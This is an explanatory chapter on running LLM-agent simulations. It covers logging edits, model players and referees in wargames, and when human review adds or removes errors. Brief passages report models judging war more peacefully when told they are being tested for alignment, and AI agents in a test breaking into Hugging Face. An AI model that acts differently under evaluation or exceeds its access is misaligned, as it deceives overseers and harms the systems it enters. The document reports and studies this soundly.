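Unlike a real tutor, a modeller can wait until the end and then go back. Unless the aim is to train people to react under pressure, it's usually better to let the run finish, read the record, and fork the run at the moment that seems to have mattered. The comparison isn't perfect, because the monitors were told whether the student's answer was right, while nobody can tell the officers whether a run was right, and even in hindsight they know only whether they like how it ended.

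### Simulating before approving

A simulation can also help someone decide whether to intervene in something outside the simulation. For example, the council clerk mentioned earlier has to approve an AI agent's text message before it goes to real phones. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) argues that people in this position control the agent's next action without seeing where it leads, and proposes showing them simulated futures before they approve anything.

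In their example, an agent wants to book flights with a one-hour connection. The traveller sees that this option has a 30% risk of delay and that a later flight would avoid that risk for $50 more. A preview for the clerk might show residents mistaking the text for a scam and making large numbers of calls to the council. The clerk could then add a phone number for people to check that the text is genuine.

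He and Lim identify three choices for the designer: how far ahead to simulate, how many futures to show and how much detail to include. More of each may reveal a problem that would otherwise go unnoticed, but it takes longer to read, and errors build up the further ahead the simulation goes. They warn that futures written by a language model may leave out important facts or be too optimistic. Their paper is a proposal with no user tests, so it's unknown whether people who see such previews make better decisions.

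The flight example works partly because airlines keep records of delays. Nobody has a similar record of how this town reacts to texts about water, so the clerk shouldn't read the share of bad runs as a probability. A preview is more useful if it gives the clerk something to check, such as whether the message looks like a scam. Comparing futures takes effort, so it makes sense to save previews for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending 1,000 texts.

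### Editing until it looks right

One stadium official sent an announcement and watched agents ignore it and head for an exit near a fire. He was frustrated at first, then realised he had been expecting the crowd to confirm his plan. If planners already know where people will go, he asked, "why do we need the simulation?" He could just as easily have dragged the agents to another exit, but that would have made the run look more sensible at the expense of its most interesting result.

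Steering makes a simulation less useful as evidence when people correct every result that surprises them and leave the rest alone. The results gradually come to match their expectations, and they may then treat that match as support for what they believed at the start.

It can happen even when every edit is harmless. Suppose texts and paper save the same amount of water, and the results for each vary by 3,000 litres from run to run, as in the earlier example. If the officers run each option once, paper will come out ahead by at least 3,000 litres about 24% of the time, by luck. Now suppose they adjust a persona and run both again whenever paper doesn't come out ahead by that much. Within five attempts, they have about a 75% chance of getting the result they want, even if none of the adjustments has any effect.

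Simulations give researchers many opportunities to produce false findings without meaning to. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) gives the example of a questionnaire, which a researcher can present to the model all at once, one section at a time or one question at a time. All three are defensible, but trying several and reporting only one makes false findings more likely. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that such choices multiply. Five wordings, three language models and two rules for repeating a failed answer make 30 versions of an experiment. Live editing adds more choices, because a researcher can intervene at any point in a run.

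It's better to keep records that let someone else distinguish the agents' own actions from the officers' edits than to ban edits. A ban would remove much of the value of a simulation that people can explore.

The modeller should begin with an untouched baseline, which means several runs from the same starting conditions in which nobody intervenes. Every fork also needs a companion from the same moment that continues without the change. Zhang and colleagues express the effect of an intervention as

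$$\Delta_t = Y(E'_t) - Y(E_t)$$

where $Y$ is the quantity of interest, such as litres used, $E'_t$ is the simulated world at time $t$ with the intervention, and $E_t$ is the world without it. They attribute this difference to the intervention alone, because the two branches share the same history. That goes too far for a single pair. After the fork the language model writes new answers in both branches, and these can differ by chance. The modeller has to continue each branch several times and compare the averages.

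Forks from a single moment also support only narrow conclusions. They can show what a denial does in a town where a particular rumour has reached particular people by day four. To find out whether denials work in general, the modeller needs forks from several runs with different rumours.

Some changes shouldn't be made partway through a run. If the modeller rewrites the nurse's persona on day five, she keeps four days of memories formed under the old one. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat a change to the agents, or to how they decide, as a new version that starts from the beginning. They treat a change to the environment as a branch that keeps the earlier days.

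A fork or a new version should never overwrite the old version. The platform saves a complete copy of each version, with a note and a link to the version it came from. Before anyone changes an existing study, the platform prompts them to choose between a fork, a new version and an edit in place. Editing in place is convenient for fixing a spelling mistake, but risky for any change that could affect the result.

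The log should record who made each change, when, what they changed and why. The reason is much more useful if the person writes it down before seeing what happens next, because almost any edit is easy to justify afterwards. In the town, part of the log might look like this.

| Run and day | Change | Reason given at the time | What to do with the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 3, day 4 | Forked; the council sends a text denying the rumour | The officers want to know whether a denial reduces hoarding | Compare it with the fork that has no denial |
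| Run 5, day 2 | Deleted a text that reached the nurse | She has no mobile phone, so this is a program error | Fix the code and repeat every run |
| Run 8, day 6 | Rewrote Mr Hale's threat to drain the reservoir | It seemed exaggerated | Keep it for exploration only |

Anyone can check the reason for the change in run 5 against the nurse's persona. The change in run 8 is based on one person's sense of how people behave. That sense may be correct, but the modeller should look for evidence, such as calls the council received in the last drought, before changing how the agents talk.

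The runs that people explore should be separate from the runs they report. While exploring, the officers can edit whatever they like. When they find an idea worth testing, the modeller fixes the personas, the language model and the schedule of interventions, and writes down which result would support the idea and how many runs there will be. The modeller then starts new runs from the first morning, and nobody makes any changes outside the schedule. If Mr Hale threatens to drain the reservoir in one of these runs, the threat stays in the results.

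## Human and model players and referees in wargames

In a wargame, people take part in the simulation, unlike the officials in the previous examples, who changed it from outside. Players act as governments, commanders or agencies in a crisis and say what they will do. A referee decides what each move achieves, and the players then choose their next moves in the changed situation. The town could hold a small wargame in which the council, the water company, the hospital and a residents' association spend an afternoon responding to a drought that gets worse every turn.

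A language model can now fill any of these seats, including the referee's. Wargames are a hard test of whether it should, because organisers often want the human players' reasoning more than the result. Daniel Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, takes up an argument by Stephen Downes-Martin, a specialist in wargames, that games go wrong when organisers treat the players' decisions as the main output and neglect the reasons behind them. (This Epstein designs crisis exercises and did not write *Why Model?*.)

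Suppose the hospital's manager cancels all operations on day three of the simulated drought. The council can ask her what she was afraid of and what news would have changed her mind. She has also practised the decision before having to make it in a real drought. A model playing her role would also give a reason, but it wouldn't be hers, and nobody at the hospital would have practised the decision.

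### Four places for a model

When a model serves as an adviser, human players can ask it for options or analysis. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is building tools for this under the name GenWar. According to the laboratory's *Generative Wargaming*, senior commanders and civilian leaders play through a crisis with AI agents, some of which advise them while others play the adversary's leaders. The laboratory promises that games that used to take months will take days, but its description includes no test of whether players with model advisers make better decisions.

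A model's advice can distort a wargame's results even when people make every decision, which looks like the safest arrangement. If five teams consult the same model and all choose a blockade, their choices may reflect the model's opinion rather than five independent judgements. Players can reduce this problem by writing down their choice and their reason before they see any advice. Doing so also gives them some protection against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

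**Adversary.** People play their own side and a model plays the other. George Mason University tried this in a 2025 wargame about an Arctic crisis, described below.

**All players.** Models play every side, so a researcher can run hundreds of games. No human reasoning comes out of them.

A language model can act as referee, deciding what the players' moves achieve, even when people play every side. In a second GenWar tool, players describe their plans in ordinary language, and an existing military simulation program, rather than a language model, works out the results from physics. This suits physical questions, such as whether a missile reaches a ship, but can't settle whether an ally believes an apology.

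### Cheaper games or false knowledge

*It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, makes an enthusiastic case for model players. It puts the cost of an ordinary game at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Good players are also busy, and an organiser who struggles to get an American general for a day has little hope of getting a Chinese or Russian official. Models trained on suitable material could play these people, so that a class of officers could plan with a simulated ally and fight a simulated enemy.

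Shorter and cheaper games would also let organisers play many instead of relying on one, and they could vary the opening. Designers tend to start with the worst case, such as a fully mobilised China and American forces in the wrong place, and China then wins. CSIS also wants organisers to keep their prompts and data so that others can repeat a game. People would still design the games, look for their weak points and analyse the results. One of the three authors leads government work at Scale AI, an AI company, and so has an interest in the conclusion.

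Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney, who work on wargames at RAND, are much more cautious. In Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?* they ask whether the topic is well studied and whether a suitable game already exists. When the topic is well studied, they accept using models to run many versions of a game or to help design a new one, because people can check the results against other evidence. The risks are higher when the topic is poorly understood, and highest when the game is also new.

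Their main objection concerns games meant to show why people make certain choices. People are good at reading other people but often misread machines, so players facing a model may learn mostly about dealing with models. In any conflict, each side acts on its own picture of the other. A human expert playing Russia is already one step removed from the real Russia, and a model adds another step while looking more precise than it is. They warn that using a model to impersonate an adversary's decision maker may produce a "mirage of knowledge".

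The two positions agree that varying the opening of a game is useful whoever plays it, and RAND does not object to repetition on familiar ground. They disagree about who should play the adversary. The difficulty for CSIS's argument is that a model is most tempting when no real adversary will take part and few experts are available, which is also when nobody can check how it plays. Running many games with one model as China shows only how that model plays China.

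### An AI-run Russia in the Arctic

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the most detailed trial of a model in the adversary's role. In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute brought together fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries for a wargame in which ChatGPT played Russia. The simulated crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

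The organisers gave the model a set of weights for the influence of different Russian institutions and a penalty for moves that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home. Each turn, the model had to produce one decision for the whole Russian state. The allies had thirty minutes to reach a majority consensus. If they failed, the alliance did nothing that turn, although countries could still act alone.

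When Norway tried to board the platform, the model, playing Russia, blocked the approach with armed coastguard ships, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and ordered deniable underwater operations. The attachés split between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument. Russia also invented a plausible-sounding legal basis for its presence, and the allies had to debate how to answer it.

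The attachés and four outside experts on Russia criticised the model mainly for playing too sensibly. It never made a direct nuclear threat, approached another head of state personally or acted rashly. It escalated steadily, sometimes with little response to NATO's actions. Wolfe attributes much of this to the instructions. The penalty encouraged caution, and the organisers had described Russia's institutions but not how Putin makes decisions, and had left out military intelligence.

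The model's explanations also covered what its moves accomplished more than why it had chosen them. As a result, the attachés could not practise working out what the other side wants, which is central to a real crisis.

A gamemaster checked every move for obvious errors, but at least two got through. Russia offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which it doesn't sell to Poland. It also declared a safety zone under a maritime convention that doesn't provide for such zones, and the Latvian attaché pointed this out during play.

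No human team played Russia in the same scenario, so the trial can't show whether people would have done better. The organisers could watch the allies disagree, which is fairly good evidence that a model can confront players with hard choices. The only check on the model's moves was whether they seemed plausible to experts, so the trial is poor evidence of what Russia would do.

Those experts were evidently available, and they would have been more useful during the game than after it. One of them could have sat beside the model with the power to replace its move, most obviously on the turn after the attempted boarding, when a humiliated leadership might have responded out of all proportion.

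### How closely model players match people

The best-known comparison of human and model players, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), is now partly out of date because it tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. An early version covered 107 national security experts, and the current one covers 214 in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president in a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait, choosing from a total of 21 possible actions over two moves. In the model games, a single model wrote the discussion of a whole six-person team and chose its actions. Each model played 80 games.

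The researchers found no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and only 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models were no closer to people. This standard is easy to meet with so few human teams. By a rough calculation, if half the expert teams chose an action, a model's rate could differ by almost 18 percentage points without the difference being statistically significant.

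The simulated discussions were worse than the choices. The players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". The simulated teams chose more actions when the researchers asked for a longer discussion. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or in other games as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did.

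Newer models may stay in character better, and organisers can check this with little effort by repeating the pacifist test on whichever model they plan to use. If opposite characters make the same moves, the personas aren't affecting play. Until a model passes, a team whose internal argument matters needs a human player in every role.

#### The second round

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), Solopova, Skorik and colleagues compared six newer models with students on American university courses. The students had played four crisis simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. Each group represented one country or organisation and picked one economic, one security and one political action from short lists. The models picked the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second.

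Taken at face value, the second figure means that the models' later choices matched the students' hardly more often than random picks would have. Each list had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time.

Two features of the study may exaggerate the drop. First, the students heard and discussed the first-round results before choosing again, whereas the published prompt asks the models for both rounds at once, so the models may have chosen without information the students had. Second, the wildfire exercise, which produced the highest agreement, had only one round, so its absence would lower the second-round average even if no model changed its behaviour.

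The study therefore can't show that models drift away from people as a crisis develops. It also gives organisers no reason to trust models in later rounds, when players react to what has just happened and a wargame usually becomes interesting. A model could reasonably make the opening moves of a minor country. After that, a person should at least approve its choices until a study has compared models and people given the same news between rounds.

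The models also justified their choices in similar ways. About a third of their explanations rested mainly on stability and de-escalation, and openly adversarial arguments were rare. This makes the models less suited to playing an aggressive government.

#### Games without people

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders chose at the same time from about thirty options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which could be false.

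At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, but none ever did. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly by showing restraint, but won six of eight games that had a time limit. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the time limit may not explain all of the difference.

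No people played, and the games had winners and losers, so the ruthlessness may partly reflect the rules. Payne argues that such games can become a powerful tool for studying strategy only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), in which eight models bargain over Greenland, also lacks a human comparison. It proposes having policy students or experts play the same game with the same eight actions and the same role descriptions.

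Games between models are still useful for rehearsal. If a deadline makes a cautious model reckless, it is worth having human teams play the crisis with and without the deadline. Human players are most useful in the turns just before it, because the models' behaviour changed so much there and nobody knows whether human behaviour would too.

### Fifty words in the instructions

ChatGPT, playing Russia, never threatened to use nuclear weapons, while the models playing leaders in Payne's games used them almost every time. The games used different model versions, but they also had different incentives, as one penalised risky moves and the other rewarded victory. Neither result therefore shows how AI in general behaves in a crisis.

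Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested how much small changes to a model's prompt and settings could reduce escalation. They had a small Mistral model play eight countries over fourteen days, with ten runs for each setting. Adding fewer than fifty words to the prompt, asking each country to think about ways to de-escalate before acting, cut the average escalation score by 57%. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers cut it by 48%.

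They take this as good news, because officials can easily restrain a model that suggests strategies. That is a fair point about advisers, although the evidence comes from one small model. It is less reassuring when the model plays an adversary. If the organisers can halve Russia's aggression with a short paragraph, they are choosing how aggressive Russia is in the game, and they need evidence for that choice.

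Models may also play differently when told they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), twenty models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given forecasts of success, public support, casualties and cost. For half of the 12,800 ratings, the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values." With that opening, the average rating fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for every model.

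The sentence also changed which fact influenced the models most. Without it, 17 of the 20 models gave the most weight to the chance of success, but with it, 12 gave the most weight to civilian casualties. The models were making a single judgement rather than playing a game, and few wargames would use such a blunt sentence. But organisers often tell a model that it is taking part in an exercise, and they should try the game without that explanation before drawing conclusions from a peaceful result.

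### Four ways to rule on a move

Downes-Martin calls the referee the dominant player, because whoever decides what moves achieve controls the world that everyone else sees. If the referee rules that the neighbours succeed in mending the leaking pipe in the park, the pressure recovers, the hospital keeps operating and the council starts to rely on volunteers. A ruling that they fail changes the rest of the game. Players get most of the attention, but Downes-Martin advises studying referees' behaviour in the same way.

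Wargamers have long argued about how referees should decide outcomes. In the 1820s, referees of the early war game Kriegsspiel rolled dice and looked up the results in tables. By the 1870s, many had switched to using their own judgement because the rules were too slow. Modern handbooks describe both methods and several mixtures of the two. The table shows four of these methods applied to the pipe.

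| Method | Who decides | In the town | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Fixed rules and data, often with dice | A table gives untrained volunteers a 40% chance, and a die settles it | The rules can't cover a move nobody foresaw |
| Semi-rigid | The rules suggest a result, which the referee may change | The referee raises the chance to 60% because one neighbour is a plumber | The referee may make exceptions for moves they like |
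| Free | The referee's own judgement | A water engineer rules that they stop the leak but break the valve | Another engineer might rule differently |
| Panel | Several people estimate the chance separately and reveal their answers together | They say 10, 50, 55, 60 and 65%, so the middle answer, 55%, counts | They may all share the same mistake |

Using the median answer stops one extreme estimate from deciding the result. In a game meant for analysis, the spread of answers is also worth keeping because it shows where knowledgeable people disagree.

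An organiser who asks a language model whether a move works is using free adjudication, perhaps without realising it. The model is attractive as a referee because it can give an answer for any move, including those no rulebook covers, but it is likely to give a somewhat different answer if asked again.

### The same referee, asked twice

Epstein measured this difference in an experiment published in October 2026. It used records of nine games about the aftermath of a real incident, in which AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Scripts played the games and took 378 actions in total. Each action came with an estimate of its chance of success and arguments for and against. The referee turned these into a target number for a roll of a twenty-sided die.

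The experiment kept every die roll the same and changed only the referee. In one case, the player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. The published rules set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, using free judgement, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

Two models refereed all the games twice under semi-rigid rules and twice under free judgement. The table gives the share of actions whose outcome changed the second time.

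| Referee | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Each game had 42 actions, and having the same model judge them again changed one to three outcomes per game under semi-rigid rules and about six under free judgement. The two models disagreed with each other only about three percentage points more often than each disagreed with itself, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference. Epstein accepts that a referee that starts from a rulebook's number is bound to vary less, but the size of the difference is useful to know. It gives organisers more reason to spend time choosing the method than choosing the model.

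#### A total that hides the changes

Epstein also tried a panel of four models from different companies as the referee. Compared with the published rules, the panel changed the outcome of 40 actions, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. A check of the overall success rate would have shown almost no difference.

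The panel itself gave no useful warning. The outcome changed about as often when its members' estimates were close together as when they were far apart. The members could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 individual rulings. Epstein didn't repeat the panel's rulings, so the experiment can't show whether a panel is steadier than a single model. The handbooks' advice also concerns panels of people, and this panel consisted of four models.

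The changed rulings sometimes affected the exercise's conclusions. One conclusion, that a new generation of AI agents would take up its predecessors' work, held in six of the nine games under the published rules and in six to nine under the other referees. When the same model refereed again, the number of games supporting this conclusion rose in one case and fell in three. The conclusion depended on only 15 rulings across the nine games.

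Another conclusion, that the players would impose a condition on releasing future agents, depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games under every referee, and a repeat changed only one game. Four conclusions from one exercise are weak evidence for a general rule, but it makes sense that a result that depends on a single roll would be fragile.

#### Consistent but perhaps wrong

The experiment tested whether each model referee ruled consistently and whether the referees agreed with each other. No human referee ruled on the same actions, so the experiment can't show which rulings were correct. Epstein plans to have two experienced wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the models' answers.

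The published rules give the same ruling every time, but the rulings can be wrong because they rely on the player's own claim about the chance of success. A claim of 60% produces a target of 9 and a claim of 90% produces a target of 3, so players who overstate their chances win more often. With bonuses for things like the number of favourable arguments, the average chance of success was 74%, compared with the 59% that players had claimed. A traditional rigid referee would use tables based on independent data.

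Scripted players also can't react. In a live game, one changed ruling alters what everybody does next, which may magnify the difference or cancel it. Epstein founded the consultancy that designed the exercise, so an independent replication with another game would be useful.

### Assigning the seats and reviewing the rulings

The organisers of a game can settle most of this before play starts. The steps below use the town's drought exercise, with the addition of a neighbouring town that draws on the same reservoir and wants more than its share.

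1. **Write down what the game should produce.** If the council wants to know how its partners would reason under pressure, or wants them to practise, those partners have to play. A game that only checks whether there are enough water tankers can do without them. The table assigns the seats for the first purpose.

| Seat | Who fills it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Council, water company, hospital | The people who hold these jobs | Their reasoning and their practice are the point of the game |
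| Residents' association | One of its members | Officials are poor judges of what annoys residents |
| Worried callers and online rumours | A model, with someone reading along | The game needs many of them, and nobody will treat them as a forecast |
| Neighbouring town | A model in routine turns, with someone who has negotiated with that town | The expert takes over when the stakes rise |
| Adviser | A model | Players see its advice after writing down their own view |
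| Referee | A water engineer, helped by a program that calculates pressure and litres | Some rulings are arithmetic and others need local knowledge |

2. **Rehearse with models in every seat.** This exposes broken rules and shows which features, such as a deadline, change the course of play. The organisers should give the neighbouring town two opposite characters and see whether its moves differ, then remove any mention of an exercise or test and run it again. They shouldn't use the rehearsal as evidence about how the real partners would behave.

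3. **Name the turns when a person takes over.** In the Arctic game the model was weakest where a real leadership might have reacted with anger or fear. For the neighbouring town, the expert could take over after a public accusation, in the last turn before a deadline, and before anything irreversible, such as closing a shared pipeline. The expert sees the model's proposed move and either accepts or replaces it, and the log keeps both versions.

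4. **Tell the model what it wants.** Wolfe recommends fixing the adversary's aim at the start and asking the model each turn which alternatives it rejected and why. The organisers can then see whether a move serves the aim. These explanations are not proof of what caused the choice, but they make an aimless move easier to spot. Someone with enough time and knowledge should also check the facts before the players see the move.

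5. **Choose the method of refereeing before the referee.** Where reliable rules or data exist, the referee should start from them and give a reason for any change before rolling the dice. If a model has to referee, semi-rigid rules are the better choice on present evidence. Whoever referees, a person should rule on any move that could decide the main conclusion.

6. **Repeat the rulings afterwards.** With a model as referee, the organisers can submit every action again with the same die rolls and report how many outcomes changed. Two people who haven't seen the original rulings should also judge a sample, including all the rulings behind the main conclusions. A repeat can reveal an unsteady referee, but only the human review has a chance of revealing one that is steadily wrong.

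7. **Publish how the rulings came about.** Epstein proposes a short statement that names the method, the exact model and its settings, the instructions it received, the results of the repeat and the human review, and the number of rulings behind each conclusion. Suppose the council's report concludes that it can rely on volunteers to mend leaks in a drought. A reader should be able to find out that this came from one ruling about four neighbours and a pipe.

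## Testing whether human intervention helps

A complete log can show that a water engineer ruled on the leaking pipe, but not whether her ruling was better than a model's would have been. People who correct, steer or referee a simulation generally believe they are improving it, but they are sometimes wrong. The council can test whether human intervention helps if it first decides what counts as an improvement.

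### Four questions about one edit

Suppose the modeller deletes the rumour that the council will cut off the water, and the officers then choose paper. Saying that the edit helped could mean any of four things, each of which needs its own measure.

| Question | Measure | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| Did the edit change the run? | Average difference between repeated forks with and without the edit | Litres used by day fourteen, with and without the rumour |
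| Did it make the simulation more accurate? | Error against real data that nobody used to build or adjust the model | Distance from the last drought's meter readings, with and without the edit |
| Did it improve the user's decision? | Quality of decisions by people who could and couldn't intervene, scored by judges who don't know which is which | Whether officers who can edit runs choose better notices than officers who can't |
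| Did the decision work in the world? | Real outcomes, compared with similar places that decided differently | Litres saved after the notice |

An intervention can change a simulation's output without making it more accurate. Deleting the rumour may cut simulated water use by a tenth but move the total further from the meter readings, because real residents hoarded water in the last drought. A more accurate simulation may make no difference to the decision if the officers would have chosen paper anyway. A decision can also improve when the simulation is inaccurate. Even if the agents imitated frightened people badly, the stadium did have only one available exit with a ramp.

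Real outcomes are the hardest to measure. If the council sends texts to one district and leaflets to another, it learns which notice works better, but not whether the simulation helped anyone choose it. A water company that serves 40 towns could let a random 20 of them use the simulation before choosing a notice, then compare their water savings with those of the other 20. Even that test would reliably detect only a very large benefit, and a single council making one decision can't measure the simulation's benefit.

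Researchers can't answer any of the four questions with usability scores or reported trust. The five officials who tried *WhatIf* filled in questionnaires about usability and workload, with no comparison group. Such scores help designers fix a confusing screen, but a misleading simulation can also be pleasant to use, and people may trust a simulation more because they have edited it until it matches their views.

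People's confidence in their own checking is also a poor guide to whether they caught a mistake. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted mistake that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the mistake in only 28 of these 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the mistake and 5.8 when they didn't.

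### When correction adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer who checks a simulation can fix wrong outputs and spoil sound ones. Let $p$ be the share of outputs that are wrong before the review, $f$ the share of those that the reviewer fixes, and $s$ the share of sound outputs that the reviewer spoils. If all errors cost the same, correction pays when

$$p\,f > (1-p)\,s$$

Suppose the water engineer reviews 1,000 agent decisions, of which 5% are wrong. She fixes 80% of the wrong ones and spoils 10% of the sound ones. That removes 40 of the 50 errors but adds 95, so the total rises from 50 to 105. Her review would reduce errors only if she spoiled less than $0.05 \times 0.8 / 0.95$, or about 4.2%, of the sound decisions.

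The engineer wrongly changes only one sound decision in ten, but there are 19 sound decisions for every wrong one, so even this low rate adds many errors. If 30% of the 1,000 decisions had been wrong, her review would have cut the errors from 300 to 130. Her review adds more errors than it removes when fewer than about 11% of the decisions are wrong, so a review that helps with today's language model may do harm with a better one.

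She could also review fewer decisions. Suppose a program flags 100 as suspicious, and 40 of them are wrong. With the same habits, she fixes 32 and spoils 6, so the number of wrong decisions falls from 50 to 24. This is the best argument for the triggers described earlier.

#### Unequal costs and errors that spread

Some errors matter more than others. If an agent reads a text on a phone it doesn't own, the comparison between texts and paper is biased, whereas an agent that waters its beans at the wrong hour hardly affects it. Let $c_w$ be the cost of leaving a wrong output in place, $c_s$ the cost of spoiling a sound one, and $k$ the cost of reviewing one output. Correction then pays when

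$$p\,f\,c_w > (1-p)\,s\,c_s + k$$

In the first example, the engineer fixes 40 errors and introduces 95. Leaving aside her time, her work is worthwhile only if the errors she fixes are on average at least 2.4 times as harmful as the ones she introduces.

In a simulation of interacting agents, part of the harm from an error comes from the later errors it causes. If each error leads to $m$ new ones in the next round, and $m$ is below 1, then over a long run each original error produces a total of $1 + m + m^2 + \dots = 1/(1-m)$ errors, including itself. The total is 2 if $m = 0.5$ and 5 if $m = 0.8$. If $m$ is 1 or more, the errors don't die out by themselves.

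Spreading makes no difference to the break-even point if both kinds of error spread equally. But suppose the agents' errors are false rumours that grow to 5 errors each, while the engineer's are small changes to garden watering that grow to 2. Her 40 fixes then prevent 200 errors and her 95 mistakes cause 190, so the review slightly reduces the total. If the growth rates are reversed, for example because she edits announcements that everyone reads, the review helps only if she spoils fewer than 1.7% of the sound decisions.

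#### What corrections do later

The best evidence on later effects comes from medicine. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, gave AI systems patient records in stages and stopped at each system's first serious mistake. They then continued each run from that point with no feedback, with only an instruction to reconsider, or with a correction that gave the problem, the right action and the reason. A fourth version put the same correction in ordinary prose. Clinicians rated 150 of these cases without knowing which continuation was which.

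The bare instruction fixed 24.8% of the mistakes, and the structured correction fixed 73.6%. But over the next two decisions, a new, unrelated and potentially harmful problem appeared in 30.2% of cases after the correction and 19.7% after the bare instruction. This difference of 10.5 percentage points is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 19.1). Only 39.6% of cases ended with the mistake fixed, an acceptable decision and no new potentially harmful problem.

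Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept relying on a correction after new test results had made it out of date. The same could happen in the town. If the modeller corrects Mr Hale on day five by telling him that the reservoir is half full, he may still be repeating it on day nine, when the reservoir is nearly empty. The modeller therefore needs to keep checking the run for several rounds after a correction.

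Every case in that experiment began with a mistake, so it can't show how often people spoil sound decisions. *SIRIS* (2026) counted both corrections and new errors when language models reviewed their own choices about whether a simulator's errors mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. Counting only the corrections would have made both reviews look useful. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) similarly sets separate limits on how often an AI leads people to lose a right answer and how often it fails to help them recover one they missed.

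### Why one fork proves little

Suppose denying the rumour saves 1,500 litres, and results vary by 3,000 litres from run to run. If the officers compare one run that has a denial with one that doesn't, the denial will appear to increase water use about 36% of the time. If they guessed at random, they would be wrong 50% of the time.

To find out how many runs they need, the officers have to choose the smallest difference worth detecting and how often they are willing to miss it. With $n$ independent runs in each group and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. At the usual 5% level, a difference counts as significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that mark 80% of the time, the true difference $\Delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Solving for $n$ gives

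$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}, \qquad d = \frac{\Delta}{\sigma}$$

Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which is 1,500 litres here, takes about 63 runs in each group. With 1,000 agents each acting once a day for a fortnight, the comparison requires nearly 1.8 million answers from the language model.

| Difference to detect | In the town | Runs in each group |
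|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 3,000 litres | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1,500 litres | 63 |
| 0.2 | 600 litres | 393 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) shows this for tests of AI agents, where detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs per agent and detecting 1 point takes 36.

The officers won't know the standard deviation in advance. *When is Enough Enough?* (2026) proposes adding runs until the estimated variance stabilizes. This is a sensible way to measure the noise, and much safer than adding runs until the result becomes significant, but the officers still have to say how many litres would change their minds. Real events vary too. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared 30 runs of a simulated technology forum with 30 separate month-long periods on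 a real forum to show the chance variation in both.

#### What pairing can save

The officers can manage with fewer runs if they pair them, giving both members of a pair the same luck. If a simulated heatwave starts early in one town, it also starts early in the other, and its effect cancels when they subtract one total from the other. For two results $X$ and $Y$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X-Y) = \mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

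If the two results in each pair have the same variance and a correlation of $\rho$, the test needs about $63(1-\rho)$ pairs instead of 63 runs in each group. With a correlation of 0.8, it needs about 13 pairs.

Such a high correlation is hard to achieve. Most programs draw random numbers from one long list, and modellers try to pair runs by starting both at the same place in it, called the seed. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) explain why this soon stops working in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. Suppose the denial leads to one extra phone call in the town. The call uses up the random number that would have decided whether the nurse waters her beans, and every later event gets a number meant for something else. The solution is to tie each number to a specific agent, day and decision. In some of their disease models, this cut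 the number of runs needed by more than a factor of ten.

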